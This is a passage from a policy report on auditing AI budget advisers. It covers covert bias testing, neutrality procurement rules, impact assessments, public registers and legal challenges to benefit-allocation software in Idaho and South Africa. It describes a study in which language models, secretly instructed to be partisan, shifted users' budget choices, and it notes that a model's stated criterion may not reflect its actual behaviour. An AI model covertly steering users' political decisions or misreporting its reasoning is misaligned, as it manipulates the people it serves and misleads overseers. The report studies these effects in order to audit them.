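An official decides the final budget, but a conversation with the model may change what the official wants. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American Democrats and Republicans to act as mayor of a city and divide its remaining funds among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. Each participant proposed a split, discussed it with a language model and submitted a final version. The researchers had instructed some models to be liberal or conservative, without telling the participants.

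People moved towards the model's politics, including people from the opposing party. The table gives the average change in percentage points of the budget:

| Participants and model | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, conservative model | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans, liberal model | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

Only the last figure, −1.8, was too uncertain to distinguish from no change. In a $100 million budget, the Democrats would have moved about $8.5 million after a conversation of typically about five messages.

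About 54% of the people who had a biased model recognised the bias. They shifted about as much as those who hadn't, although the sample may have been too small to reveal a difference. The biased models used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different things, such as the safety of citizens or a more equitable society. A manager who checks transcripts for pushy language would probably miss this difference.

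Fisher's experiment used GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, and instructed it to be partisan. The participants weren't officials, had no real money to spend and answered right after using the model. A budget team with briefing papers and weeks to argue may change its allocations less. An agency can find out by having officials record their own split before they consult the model. Fisher's participants did this and still changed their allocations, so a record won't prevent the effect, but an auditor can use it to measure the change.

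### A test protocol

The agency should test the complete system that staff will use, including its standing instructions, documents and settings. Any of these can change how the system divides the budget, so a supplier's results for the model alone are not enough.

| Test | What the tester changes | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs of fixed cases | Nothing | The split varies only a little |
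| Paired prompts | Only the group | The split stays the same unless the declared weights justify a change |
| Rewording | Phrasing, order of programmes, length of answer | The split stays the same |
| Declared weights | The weights in the instructions | The split changes as the arithmetic requires |
| Re-run after an update | The model's version | Any change is within the earlier run-to-run variation |

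An agency could reasonably start with about 20 test cases drawn from its real work. Each case should state the cost of every programme, the number of people it helps, their incomes and what they gain. If these details are missing, the model has to guess them, and the tester can't tell whether its proposed budget reflects a guess about need or a preference for a group. The agency should withhold some cases from the supplier so that nobody can tune the model to pass them.

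Paired prompts matter because comparing cases that differ in several ways can mislead. Zhao and colleagues found that the odds of choosing the patient's autonomy were 5.7 times as high when an individual made the decision as when a committee did, but the individuals and committees appeared in different medical cases. To isolate the effect of the decision-maker, the researchers would have to use the same case and change only who decides.

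To check the declared weights, the tester can reuse the L and H programmes from the discussion of welfare weights. The tester gives the model the incomes, payments and formula, and confirms that it ranks H first when ε is 1 and L first when ε is 1.3. A model that gives sixty correct answers in a row could still have an error rate of about 5%.

Testing how a model splits a budget between programmes takes more information. If every extra pound in a programme brings the same gain, applying the weights puts all the money into one programme. The test case must therefore specify how the gains shrink as each programme grows. An agency that knows all this can calculate the split exactly in a spreadsheet, which is safer than asking a language model to do the weighing. The model can still find the figures and draft the explanation.

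Han and colleagues suggest that designers ask a model to report the criterion it used. The answer may help officials question a recommendation, but the tester should check it against the splits, because a plausible answer doesn't prove that the model used that criterion.

### How many runs a paired test needs

Suppose a council asks a model to divide £100 million among six services, one of which insulates the homes of 5,000 households. In version N of the prompt, these households live in the north of the city, and in version S they live in the south. Their incomes and savings on heating are the same in both versions. The model gives insulation an average of 12% of the budget in version N and 10% in version S, so it appears to give insulation £2 million more because the households live in the north.

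That difference could be due to chance if the answers vary enough between runs. DeepSeek's pension share for Spain had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 2.75 points across its six runs. With the same spread and six runs of each version, the 95% range for the council's difference would be −1.5 to 5.5 points, which includes zero. With 30 runs of each, it would be 0.6 to 3.4 points.

A tester can estimate the number of runs in advance:

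runs per version = 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ smallest difference that matters)²

This gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The spreads reported in the study of Spain and Germany lead to very different requirements:

| Model and spending area | Standard deviation | Runs per version to detect 2 points | Runs per version to detect 1 point |
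|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, Spanish pensions | 0.76 | 3 | 10 |
| DeepSeek, Spanish pensions | 2.75 | 30 | 119 |
| Claude, German pensions | 3.78 | 57 | 225 |
| DeepSeek, Spanish health | 5.71 | 128 | 512 |

The formula underestimates how many runs are needed when its result is below about ten, so ten is a sensible minimum. Testers should also measure the spread separately for each case, since Claude's spread was five times as large for German pensions as for Spanish ones. The share DeepSeek proposed for Spanish health ranged from 7% to 24%, and an official who asked only once could have received either figure.

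Testing 20 cases with 30 runs of both versions takes 1,200 requests and creates a risk of false alarms. Even if the model treats both versions of every case the same, one test in 20 will, on average, appear to show a difference. The tester should repeat any test that shows a difference, using fresh runs, before anyone acts on the result. Repeated runs of one prompt don't reveal the effect of wording, so the tester should write several phrasings before seeing any results and divide the runs among them.

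The supplier may replace the model even if the agency changes nothing. In the study of Spain and Germany, only Claude's identifier included a date. A supplier can reuse an undated name for a newer model, so someone repeating the experiment under the same name might test different software. The contract should require a fixed version and notice of changes, and the agency should rerun every test case before staff use the replacement.

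### What neutrality could mean for a budget

US agencies must also require the language models they buy to be politically neutral. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a White House memo known as M-26-04, requires models to be truthful and "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to add these requirements to their purchasing procedures, and the memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

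The memo never defines neutrality for a decision that has to favour somebody. Several definitions are possible, and they lead to different budgets:

| Meaning of "neutral" | Consequence for a budget |
|---|---|
| An equal share for every programme | Splitting one programme into two doubles its money |
| An equal weight for every pound | The H programme beats the L programme |
| The same shares as last year | Past governments' priorities continue |
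| No opinion | The official gets no split |
| No change when only a group's name changes | Income weights are allowed, but unexplained favouritism is not |

A model that refuses to give opinions can still influence people politically. The control model in Fisher and colleagues' study declined to take a position on 76% of the questions in a political test. Yet in a separate task about unfamiliar policies, it moved both Democrats and Republicans towards the liberal side on topics that liberals usually support. An agency also can't rely on telling a model to be objective. *PolBiX* (Jakob, Harbecke and colleagues, 2025) tested for political bias in fact-checking by changing wording, and found that such an instruction did not remove the bias that a few models showed.

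The last definition in the table is the only one that an agency can both test and combine with a minister's choice of weights. It also fits the memo's exception for judgements that the user requests. If the agency puts its declared weights in the prompt, the official can see them and the developer hasn't hidden them in the model. But the rule for developers covers only what they "intentionally" encode, so it wouldn't apply to a model that favours the north of a city by accident, though a paired test would detect this.

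Under the memo, an agency that wants more than the basic documents may ask a supplier for its bias evaluations, including results from pairs of prompts on political topics, but it doesn't have to. The supplier runs these tests itself. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects to this self-evaluation and to the weak rule for existing contracts, which agencies need to change only "to the extent practicable". An agency can avoid relying only on the supplier's tests by running its own budget cases before it buys.

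Suppliers may still hesitate to apply a declared weight if they don't know what the government will call ideological. In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many federal agencies, drafted a contract clause that would ban programming AI systems to favour "ideological dogma" and described diversity, equity and inclusion as one. Under the draft, the government could suspend a system over compliance concerns and charge the supplier for decommissioning it if the contract ended over a breach, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026).

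After industry objected, GSA published a revision in June that capped this liability and let suppliers try to fix problems first, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The privacy group EPIC and its allies say the latest draft still doesn't explain how to measure objectivity or neutrality. A budget agency could reduce this uncertainty by writing its declared weights, its paired cases and the largest acceptable difference into the contract, so the supplier knows in advance what counts as a failure.

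## Writing and publishing the impact assessment

The algorithmic impact assessment is the obvious place for an agency to publish the results of testing its software against its declared weights. Many agencies already have to write an assessment, although the usual forms seldom include questions about weights.

### What the forms ask about groups

Besides Canada's questionnaire, there is the fundamental rights impact assessment, which Article 27 of the EU AI Act will require from public bodies that use high-risk systems. Dutch agencies use the IAMA, a human rights assessment for algorithms. The European Law Institute, a non-profit body of lawyers, judges and academics, wrote its *Model Rules on Impact Assessment of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) as a proposal that countries inside or outside the EU could adopt.

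| Form | What the agency must say about groups | Nearest question to a weight |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's questionnaire | Which groups will suffer most, whether the agency has tested performance by traits such as age and race, and whom it consulted | What trade-offs exist between clients' interests and the programme's objectives |
| EU fundamental rights assessment | Which categories of people the system is likely to affect, and the risks of harm to them | None |
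| Dutch IAMA, 2021 text | Which fundamental rights the algorithm affects, and how seriously | Whether the public values behind the algorithm can be ranked |
| European Law Institute, extended version | Whether the system could discriminate, and how the agency defines fairness | What the system optimises for, and how much each parameter matters |

None of these questions would make an agency state a welfare weight. Canadian departments answer the most detailed questions about groups. Under the Government of Canada's 2025 text, a department that finds its system works less well for some clients than for others answers yes or no to whether the difference is justified. The text gives no standard for deciding, but a declared weight could supply one. The question about trade-offs covers conflicts between clients and the department, but not conflicts between groups of clients. The text's example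 traits do not include income, so a department could test every trait on the list and never compare L households with H households.

Article 27 deals with harm to people's rights. If a benefit system consistently ranks one town's applicants slightly below another's, the agency may see no rights violation and leave the pattern out of the assessment. *AI in the public sector*, by the Dutch legal consultancy ICTRecht, explains that agencies may choose their own format as long as they cover the required content. An agency could therefore add its weights without waiting for a new law.

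According to ICTRecht, the IAMA covers any algorithm that may affect fundamental rights, including simple fixed rules, and a revision in February 2026 aligned it with the AI Act. The 2021 version came closer to addressing weights by having agencies consider whether they could rank values such as efficiency and equal treatment. But two agencies that both ranked equal treatment first could still give poorer households very different weights.

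The European Law Institute's questions come closest. A truthful answer to "What is the system designed to optimise for?" would have revealed that the American health software predicted patients' costs instead of their needs. The question about parameters is less useful because, as in California's climate index, an input's weight in the formula can differ from its effect on the result. These two questions and the one about the definition of fairness appear only in the extended version of the questionnaire.

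The institute's team left most of the risk scores in its screening questionnaire for others to set, saying it lacked the technical expertise and political legitimacy. The people who design a form shouldn't choose welfare weights either, but they can require the authority to state the ones it has chosen.

### What a claimant can learn from a published assessment

The Government of Canada's assessment that put a tool for prioritising benefit recalculations at Level I also shows how little a completed form may reveal. Staff have to recalculate an employment insurance benefit when new information arrives about a claim. There are about 300,000 recalculations a year, and during the pandemic the number passed 1.7 million. The assessment describes a model that sorts the older ones by whether the benefit should rise, fall or stay the same. The programme can then close the claims classed as staying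 the same, and officers can concentrate on the others.

A claimant who found this document would learn that staff check a random sample of the claims that the model predicts will stay the same, and that an officer will recalculate a claim if the claimant enquires. But few claimants would know to enquire, because the department does not have to tell them about a Level I system.

The assessment gives one accuracy figure, 90%, for claims with no change in benefit. This could mean that the model recognises 90% of the claims that should stay the same, or that 90% of the claims it puts in that class belong there. Closing 100,000 claims would leave 10,000 with the wrong benefit under the second reading, but could leave more or fewer under the first. A claimant couldn't work out from either reading how many people would have been owed more money, or who they were.

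The department describes the worst case as someone who qualifies for a higher rate but is classified as "no change". Yet its answer to the question about trade-offs begins "No trade-offs". Saving officers' time while underpaying some claimants is a trade-off. It may well be a good one, since a backlog also keeps underpaid people waiting, but the department would have to estimate both effects to know.

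Staff used the same paragraph about reducing the backlog to answer six questions, including those on why the effects on rights and on equality would be small. They had not consulted anyone outside the federal government or done a Gender-based Analysis Plus, Canada's standard method for examining how a policy affects different groups. They had a process for testing the data for bias but had not published it.

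Veterans who claim disability benefits get more direct information. Veterans Affairs Canada published its assessment of automation in disability benefit decisions on the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* in January 2024, and its assessment of the tool that summarises applicants' records in February 2026. The department tells applicants in the decision letter if the tool helped to process their claim. They can request a copy of the summary and compare it with their own records to see if anything is missing.

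An employee can approve a claim from the summary alone, but must review the whole file before refusing one. This suggests that the department considers a wrongful refusal worse than a wrongful approval, though it doesn't say how much worse in its guidance for applicants. The rule offers less protection to someone whose claim is approved for too little because the summary left something out. The department also tells applicants that it successfully compared decisions made with and without the tool, but doesn't tell them how often the decisions differed.

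According to Veterans Affairs Canada's *Gender-based Analysis Plus (GBA Plus)*, the disability programme monitors sex, language, age, geography, disability and some details of military service. These data are enough to run the programme but not to report all its effects on different groups, so the department is seeking more from the national statistics agency. Until then, a useful impact assessment would name the groups the department cannot measure.

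### Public registers

People can't look up an assessment if they don't know the system exists. Canada published its first government-wide AI register in November 2025. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries, from 42 departments and agencies. An entry lists the system's name, main users, developer, capabilities, data sources and results.

Das and colleagues found that the entries emphasise technical capability and efficiency, and give much less information about how staff use their own judgement, what training they receive and how they handle uncertain outputs. They call this "visibility without contestability". Because the researchers studied what departments had written rather than the systems themselves, their findings are better evidence of what the public can read than of what happens in the departments. They also sorted the descriptions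 by judgement and discussion, without calculating how far their codings agreed.

They also report that 86% of the systems are for internal use, but internal systems can still affect the public. For example, only staff use the British model for Universal Credit advances, but its flags delay people's payments. A register should record whose money or services a system affects, as well as who operates it.

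A register should also link each system to its assessment. World Privacy Forum (2024) counted 22 published Canadian assessments, while Canada's later register lists 409 systems. Many of the 409 are early projects or office tools that need no assessment, so the difference doesn't prove that departments broke the rules. If every entry had a link to an assessment or gave a reason why none was needed, outsiders could tell whether departments had complied.

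Since 2024, UK central government departments have had to publish records for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or deal with the public directly. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records in January 2025. A record can also leave out a lot, as the one for the advances model does.

The Dutch register covers national and local government, but when it opened in December 2022 no law required agencies to file entries. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit found 433 AI systems across 70 national government organisations, and about 5% of them were in the register. Individual entries can still be informative. Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check, its abandoned welfare fraud model, described which employees handled a flagged application and in what order. Das and colleagues found this kind of detail missing in Canada.

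These counts depend on someone looking for systems that agencies have not declared. An auditor can do this on a smaller scale by comparing the register with the agency's software contracts and asking about every system that appears only in the contracts.

### Whether assessments change the system

Canadian departments should complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use. Comparing the two versions could show whether the first one led to any changes. But Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat guidance only requires departments to publish the final results, so outsiders cannot make the comparison, even though publishing both versions would take almost no extra work.

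An impact assessment sometimes seems to come too late to matter. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive requires departments to release the final results before a system goes into production. But a second Government of Canada assessment for the employment insurance backlog describes a "one-shot" model that "has been used" to sort claims. The past tense suggests that staff wrote or revised the description after the model had run, when an assessment could no longer affect a single-use model.

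Measuring outcomes by group has had clearer effects. Because of such tests, Amsterdam adjusted its fraud model and then abandoned it, and the manufacturer of the American health software worked on a better target. These cases became well known partly because something changed, so they can't show how often testing works. But in both cases, the results gave someone a specific problem to fix, which a paragraph about reducing a backlog does not.

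Das and colleagues warn that registers can turn accountability into a "performative compliance exercise". One safeguard is to require an authority to revisit its predictions. Under the European Law Institute's rules, an authority would review its system after six months of use and every two years after that, and publish the amended report. It would have to review the system sooner if there were signs of substantial harm that it had not foreseen in the first report.

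### A weighting statement

A weighting statement is a published page that gives a system's declared weights, its measured implicit weights and the difference between them. An agency could attach one to any of the four forms.

Suppose an energy ministry uses an AI grants adviser to choose between two insulation schemes that cost the same, and can afford only one. Scheme L would save each of 1,000 L households £100 a year, and scheme H would save each of 1,000 H households £350 a year. The adviser recommends scheme H. It also screens households that apply to join a scheme, and recommends refusing those it classifies as ineligible.

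| Field | Entry for the grants adviser |
|---|---|
| Groups considered | L households (income £15,000) and H households (income £45,000) |
| Groups left out | People in hostels, who pay no heating bill; disabled people, whom the data do not identify |
| Target outcome | Yearly saving on heating bills; warmer rooms do not count |
| Declared weights | L 2.46, H 0.59, a ratio of 4.17 (ε = 1.3, reference income £30,000) |
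| Who set them | The energy minister, on 2 March 2026, before the first ranking |
| Measured implicit weights | A ratio between 1.11 and 1.20, from test cases with varied savings |
| Gap | L households get 27% to 29% of their declared weight relative to H households; cause not yet known |
| Error ratio (wrongful refusal ÷ wrongful payment) | Declared: 1. Implied by the 20% threshold: 0.25 |
| Results under other weights | Scheme H is first if ε is below 1.14, and scheme L if it is above |
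| Date and version | Version 3.2, tested on 5 October 2026; next test after any retraining, or by October 2027 |

An official reading this page would see that the recommendation contradicts the minister's decision. Scheme L should come first whenever a pound for an L household counts more than 3.5 times as much as a pound for an H household. The minister set this ratio at 4.17, but the software's recommendation implies a ratio of at most 1.20. The software also uses the wrong error ratio. The minister had declared refusing an eligible household and paying an ineligible one equally bad, but the software treats the refusal as only a quarter as bad.

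The target is also worth checking, because a household that couldn't afford to heat its home may use the insulation to keep warmer instead of cutting its bill. Counting only bill savings would then understate what L households gain, and even a correct ratio of 4.17 would not fully make up for that.

The list of groups left out will never be complete, since an agency may not know whom it has overlooked. It should at least include every group that staff or outside organisations raised during consultation, with the reason for leaving it out. Otherwise the agency could avoid publishing an awkward comparison by choosing groups between which the software is neutral.

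Figures such as 4.17 can look more exact than they are. Economists disagree about ε, and an auditor's estimate of the implicit weight depends on the test cases. But readers need to accept only that the right ratio is above 3.5. The measured range is so far below 3.5 that better tests are unlikely to change the conclusion. If the measured range had been 3 to 5, the ministry should have reported that it couldn't tell whether the software was following the minister's weights on this choice.

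Another objection is political. People often agree on a decision while disagreeing about the reasons for it, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an "incompletely theorized agreement". Some members of a parliament might back scheme L to reduce poverty and others to bring work to their districts. Announcing that a poor household's pound counts 4.17 times as much as a richer one's could break up their majority. The short life of the American income weights gives this objection some support.

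If ministers don't state the number, however, the developer's choices determine it. The entry for other weights also makes agreement easier than the objection assumes. A member who favours an ε of 1.2 and one who favours 1.5 both prefer scheme L, so they can both vote for it without settling their argument. The objection is stronger where a small change in ε would reverse many decisions, but in that case legislators would have good reason to argue about the number.

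### Who should see what

Most people affected by the grants adviser will not read a table of ratios. The public summary could be as short as this:

> The minister wants £1 saved by a household on £15,000 to count as much as about £4 saved by a household on £45,000. In October's tests, the software counted it as only about £1.15. It recommended the scheme for better-off households, although the minister's weights favour the other scheme. Staff will not use its rankings until the developer has corrected this.

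The full statement should be one click away. Officials should see the results under other weights alongside each recommendation, before they decide. Auditors need the records behind the statement: the inputs, score and predicted gain for each case, the software version, the official's decision and the test cases. Because these records contain personal data, auditors should work under confidentiality rules. The public version should omit figures for groups so small that readers could identify someone.

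Agencies often worry that disclosure will help applicants cheat, and the European Law Institute's questionnaire has them consider the risk that people will game the system. The danger depends on what they publish. A list of the signs that trigger a fraud check could help a dishonest claimant avoid one. Publishing the error ratio would reveal the threshold (a ratio of 0.25 means a threshold of 20%), but knowing the threshold is little help to someone who can't calculate their own score.

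Welfare weights create an incentive to misreport income. Suppose a charity applies for money to insulate the homes of 1,000 H households, saving each £100. Falsely describing 200 of them as L households would raise the weighted value of its bid from £59,000 to £96,400. But even if the weights were secret, applicants would probably guess that serving poorer people helps their bid. Checking a sample of households against tax or benefit records is a better defence than secrecy, and the agency can concentrate these checks on bids that would lose without the claimed L households.

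Trade secrets are a weaker reason for keeping the statement private. The declared weights belong to the minister, and an auditor can measure the implicit weights from the software's recommendations without seeing its source code. A supplier has a better case for protecting the individual scores, because a competitor could use thousands of them to imitate the model. The European Law Institute would let an authority restrict access to source code and training data to protect legitimate interests, but the authority would still have to publish an edited report and give the supervisory body the full one.

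### Contract terms for suppliers

An agency can publish all this only if the supplier provides the information. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat warns departments in its guidance that licences and trade secrets may limit how far they can access and test software they have bought. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) examined state AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah. It found that 77% of the provisions were boilerplate, while 5.3% addressed transparency and 2.4% addressed fairness and accountability. These are shares of provisions, so they don't measure how many contracts lack such terms, and one well-written clause might be enough. But some of the contracts last a decade or more, so an agency that leaves the clause out may have to go without it for years.

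The contract should require the supplier to state, for each version of the software, what the model predicts and where the training data came from. The supplier should also hand over the score and predicted gain for every case, in a format the auditor can analyse. The agency and its auditor need the right to run their own test cases and publish the results without the supplier's consent. The European Law Institute adds that the authority's own staff should carry out the final tests, on equipment the authority uses and under realistic conditions. It would extend the supplier's duties to any company that provides the data.

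The supplier should also give the agency a plain-language account of the facts for the public summary. The agency should write the summary itself, because a supplier has little reason to publicise a gap like the one in the grants adviser. If part of the payment depended on delivery of both the data and this account, the supplier would have a reason to provide them on time.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes standard clauses for responsible AI and a fact sheet that every supplier must provide before a state awards or renews a contract. Including renewals matters because suppliers add AI features to older software, so an agency may acquire an advisory system without intending to.

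A small agency may have too little bargaining power to insist on any of this alone. Many American governments buy through cooperative agreements, in which one state negotiates a contract that others can adopt. The federation warns that these agreements can lock many governments into the same weak terms. They could also spread good terms if the negotiating state includes the weighting statement and the right to test.

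## Giving people and groups a way to challenge a recommendation

People can see from a weighting statement that a system works against them, but the statement doesn't change anybody's payment. They need contestability to get a payment changed, meaning the practical ability to learn of a recommendation, dispute it and have it changed. They may want to dispute a fact about themselves, the way the agency applied its rule, or the weights in the rule.

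In Idaho, Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, pays for adults with developmental disabilities to live at home instead of in an institution. The state uses software to set a yearly spending limit for each person. An assessor records the person's needs, such as help with eating, and the software starts from a fixed sum and adds or subtracts an amount for each answer. According to the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), the software started one woman's 2011–12 budget at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age and added $8,881.87 because of her living situation, before making further adjustments.

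She could object that the assessor recorded her age incorrectly, or that the software put her home in the wrong category. An ordinary appeal can correct either mistake by checking the file against her evidence. But she might accept every entry and still argue that nobody should lose $3,190.68 for being her age. An appeal can seldom resolve that objection, because the person hearing the appeal has to apply the same rule to everyone.

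But the rule often caused the problem. In July 2011 Idaho changed the tool's weights, variables and starting sum, and many people's budgets then fell, according to Midpage, a case-law site. The letters gave the new amount but no reason. Someone whose needs hadn't changed could have checked their whole file and found no mistake.

### The case against Idaho's budget tool

Participants sued in 2012, and in March 2016 the federal court ruled in *K.W. v. Armstrong* that the tool was unreliable enough to violate due process, the American guarantee of fair procedure. The state had started with 3,512 records from 2009 and 2010 to build the tool, then discarded about 1,300 that were plainly wrong. Of the rest, 643 had Medicaid numbers that matched nothing in the state's systems. Others were incomplete or absurd, including one with a budget of $24 million. This left only 733 usable records, about a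 fifth of the original set, and one region had far fewer of them than its size warranted.

The state replied that 733 records were enough for a statistically valid result, and that the average participant spent less than the limit. The court pointed out that the average can look fine while hundreds of people have too little. The state's staff estimated that the tool gave up to 10% or 15% of participants an inadequate budget. Nobody had counted them, and the state had not recalculated the tool each year, although it knew it should.

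Appeals were a weak remedy. A hearing officer could uphold a decision or send it back, but could not change a budget. Managers could raise a budget only for the participant's "health and safety", which the state had never defined. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian, and people who helped with an ordinary appeal mostly had to do so unpaid. When a lawyer asked how the state made sure that someone without family or an advocate could appeal, the programme manager answered, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

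The court gave the state 90 days to produce four plans: to let participants use the relevant parts of the assessment booklet at a hearing, to ensure each had a suitable representative before confirming a cut, to define "health and safety", and to improve the tool and test it regularly. In a later settlement, the state agreed to build a new model with help from participants and an outside expert, according to the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*.

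Idaho still doesn't have that model. The publisher of the replacement tool refused to let participants see its manual, and when a judge ruled against this secrecy, the publisher stopped working with the state. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025) held the health department in contempt for missing a June 2022 deadline. By January 2026 the department was back at "square one", according to the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026). The participants have won most of the important rulings, but agencies need much longer to replace a bad tool with a good one than courts need to strike it down.

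### South Africa's automated grant checks

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 (about $23) a month to working-age adults with little or no income. People have to apply online. Software then checks their names against government databases and gets the total they received that month from their banks. If the total is more than R624, the agency refuses the grant. Two non-profit groups, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, challenged these rules.

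They won on most points in January 2025, when Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court of South Africa found both checks unconstitutional in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025). Both sides accepted that the databases were out of date. The bank check counted every deposit as income. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley gives examples of deposits that are not income, including a temporary loan and money received on another person's behalf.

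The government argued that such a large scheme needed protection against fraud, and that no other method measured income as reliably. The judge agreed that the government could have safeguards, but found that it was using these to hold down the number of recipients. The government estimated that 18.3 million people qualified, but had budgeted for 10.5 million. In this report's terms, the checks gave very little weight to wrongful refusals.

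The judgment also covered the rule's central numbers, which few challenges do. Twala declared both the R624 limit and the R370 payment invalid, because inflation had reduced their value and the government could not explain why they no longer followed any measure of poverty. He ordered the minister to produce a plan within four months for raising both amounts, taking prices and the official food poverty line into account, but he did not set the new amounts himself.

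The government appealed. *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that at the hearing on 25 August 2026, the Treasury said expanding the grant could cost up to R139 billion a year, and judges asked whether people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online. The Supreme Court of Appeal had not ruled by 25 November (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). An appeal normally suspends a High Court order in South Africa, so the government may still be screening applicants under the rules that Twala struck down almost two years earlier.

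### What a claimant needs at each step

To challenge a recommendation, a claimant first has to know that software played a part in the decision. The agency should say so in the decision letter. It should also tell the claimant when the software flags a claim and this only delays a payment, because a claimant who is waiting may never get a decision to appeal against.

British law is of limited help here. It used to ban fully automated decisions with significant effects, with some exceptions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 instead requires organisations to inform people about such decisions and let them comment, ask for a human to intervene and contest the outcome. These safeguards apply only if no human is meaningfully involved. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), from the British data protection regulator, notes that many organisations class their systems as "decision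 support" instead. The Universal Credit advances model probably falls outside the safeguards, because an employee looks at each flagged request.

The claimant then needs reasons specific enough to answer. Idaho proposed a form with a box for assessors to tick if they had "observed or verified" a change in the person's needs. The court rejected the form because nobody can dispute a verification without knowing what the assessor relied on. A South African applicant would need the date and amount of the deposit that took them over R624 to show that it was a loan.

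The EU's Court of Justice set a standard for such explanations in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The credit agency could instead explain how much different personal data would have changed the result. Under the *SCHUFA* ruling, some scores count as automated decisions in themselves, so this right could extend to benefit scores that staff rely on heavily.

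Article 86 of the EU AI Act goes further in one respect, because it also covers decisions that people make based on a high-risk system's output. Someone who believes such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the agency to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only to systems classed as high-risk, so claimants may have to wait until December 2027 to use it. It entitles them to an explanation but not a new decision. Agencies also have an older duty to state reasons, which Pavlidis and Kastanas examine alongside the Act.

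People cannot easily test the reasons for a recommendation without the data and scoring guide behind them. Idaho had refused to let participants use the assessment booklet at hearings because its publisher feared copying. The court found that a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars, and that a confidentiality order would protect the publisher well enough. The ACLU of Idaho reports that when the same argument arose over the replacement tool, a judge said that keeping the manual from people throughout an appeal "defies logic". Under the EU court's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a company that claims trade secrets gives the material to a regulator or judge, who decides how much the person may see. An agency can avoid years of litigation by settling what people may see in the software purchase contract.

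The reviewer must be able to consider new evidence and change the result. In South Africa, the rules barred applicants from adding evidence on appeal, and the government conceded that this was too narrow. If an old database wrongly listed an applicant as employed, they could appeal only on the information already used to reject them. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the two groups told the court it was a "massive red flag" that the agency rejects 99% of these appeals.

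Claimants still need money for food while they wait for a decision on their appeal. Since the Supreme Court decided *Goldberg v. Kelly* in 1970, American states have had to offer a hearing before they stop welfare payments. In Idaho, a court order restored participants' budgets to their levels before July 2011, and the settlement later let people keep the older budget if it was higher. Continuing payments during an appeal makes the state bear the cost of its own delays. It also means paying some people who will lose their appeals, so an agency may reasonably set a time limit on appeals that it can decide quickly.

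One person's successful appeal should help others in the same position. If an appeal shows that the software counted a loan as income, the agency should search its records for similar deposits and correct those cases without waiting for more appeals. Suppose a fault affects 3,000 people and 60 of them appeal. If the agency corrects only those 60 cases, the other 2,940 people are left with the wrong payment.

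### Challenges by groups

AI systems that advise on budgets and climate spending don't turn down individual people, so those who lose out have to bring a challenge as a group. The best time to do this is before the agency adopts the weights.

One way is to publish the proposed weights and invite comments. Idaho did this with its replacement budget model, taking comments from 26 November to 31 December 2021, according to OPEN MINDS's *Idaho Medicaid Releases Plans For A New Resource Allocation Model* (2021). But the assessment's publisher was withholding the manual from participants, so they could not fully check how it worked. The main American statute on rule-making also exempts rules on grants and benefits from compulsory comment, unless another law requires it. An agency that wants useful comments should publish the proposed ε, the reference income and any threshold, along with a list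 of the groups and places that would gain or lose. It should answer the main objections before it runs the first ranking.

If the agency ignores the comments, a group that wants to go to court needs standing, the legal right to bring a case. South Africa grants standing broadly, and the two groups in the grant case sued both in their own name and in the public interest. In Idaho, 16 people represented about 3,600 participants, but each of them had an individual budget to challenge. Standing would be harder to establish for a resident of a district that narrowly missed a climate label, because they would have to show that the label would probably have brought them some benefit, and the grants that follow it are uncertain.

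Equality law can help people challenge a recommendation without having to prove that they personally lost money. British public bodies must consider how their policies affect people with protected characteristics such as race, sex and disability. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The same reasoning could apply to a council that never tests its AI budget adviser for bias. However, the duty does not require a body to choose a particular result, and income is not a protected characteristic. Scotland and Wales have a separate duty on socio-economic disadvantage, which is more relevant to welfare weights.

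Legislators can change the weights or the money directly, though that doesn't always help the people who complained. In 2022 Idaho's legislature approved higher pay for companies that care for people with disabilities, partly to prepare for the new budget model. When the model wasn't delivered, legislators took some of the money back. The cut is $21.8 million in the year from July 2026, according to News From The States, and one provider warned that it could force some companies to close. A legislative hearing on an advisory system should cover who would bear the cost of a change, as well as whether the system is fair.

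### Re-running a ranking with other weights

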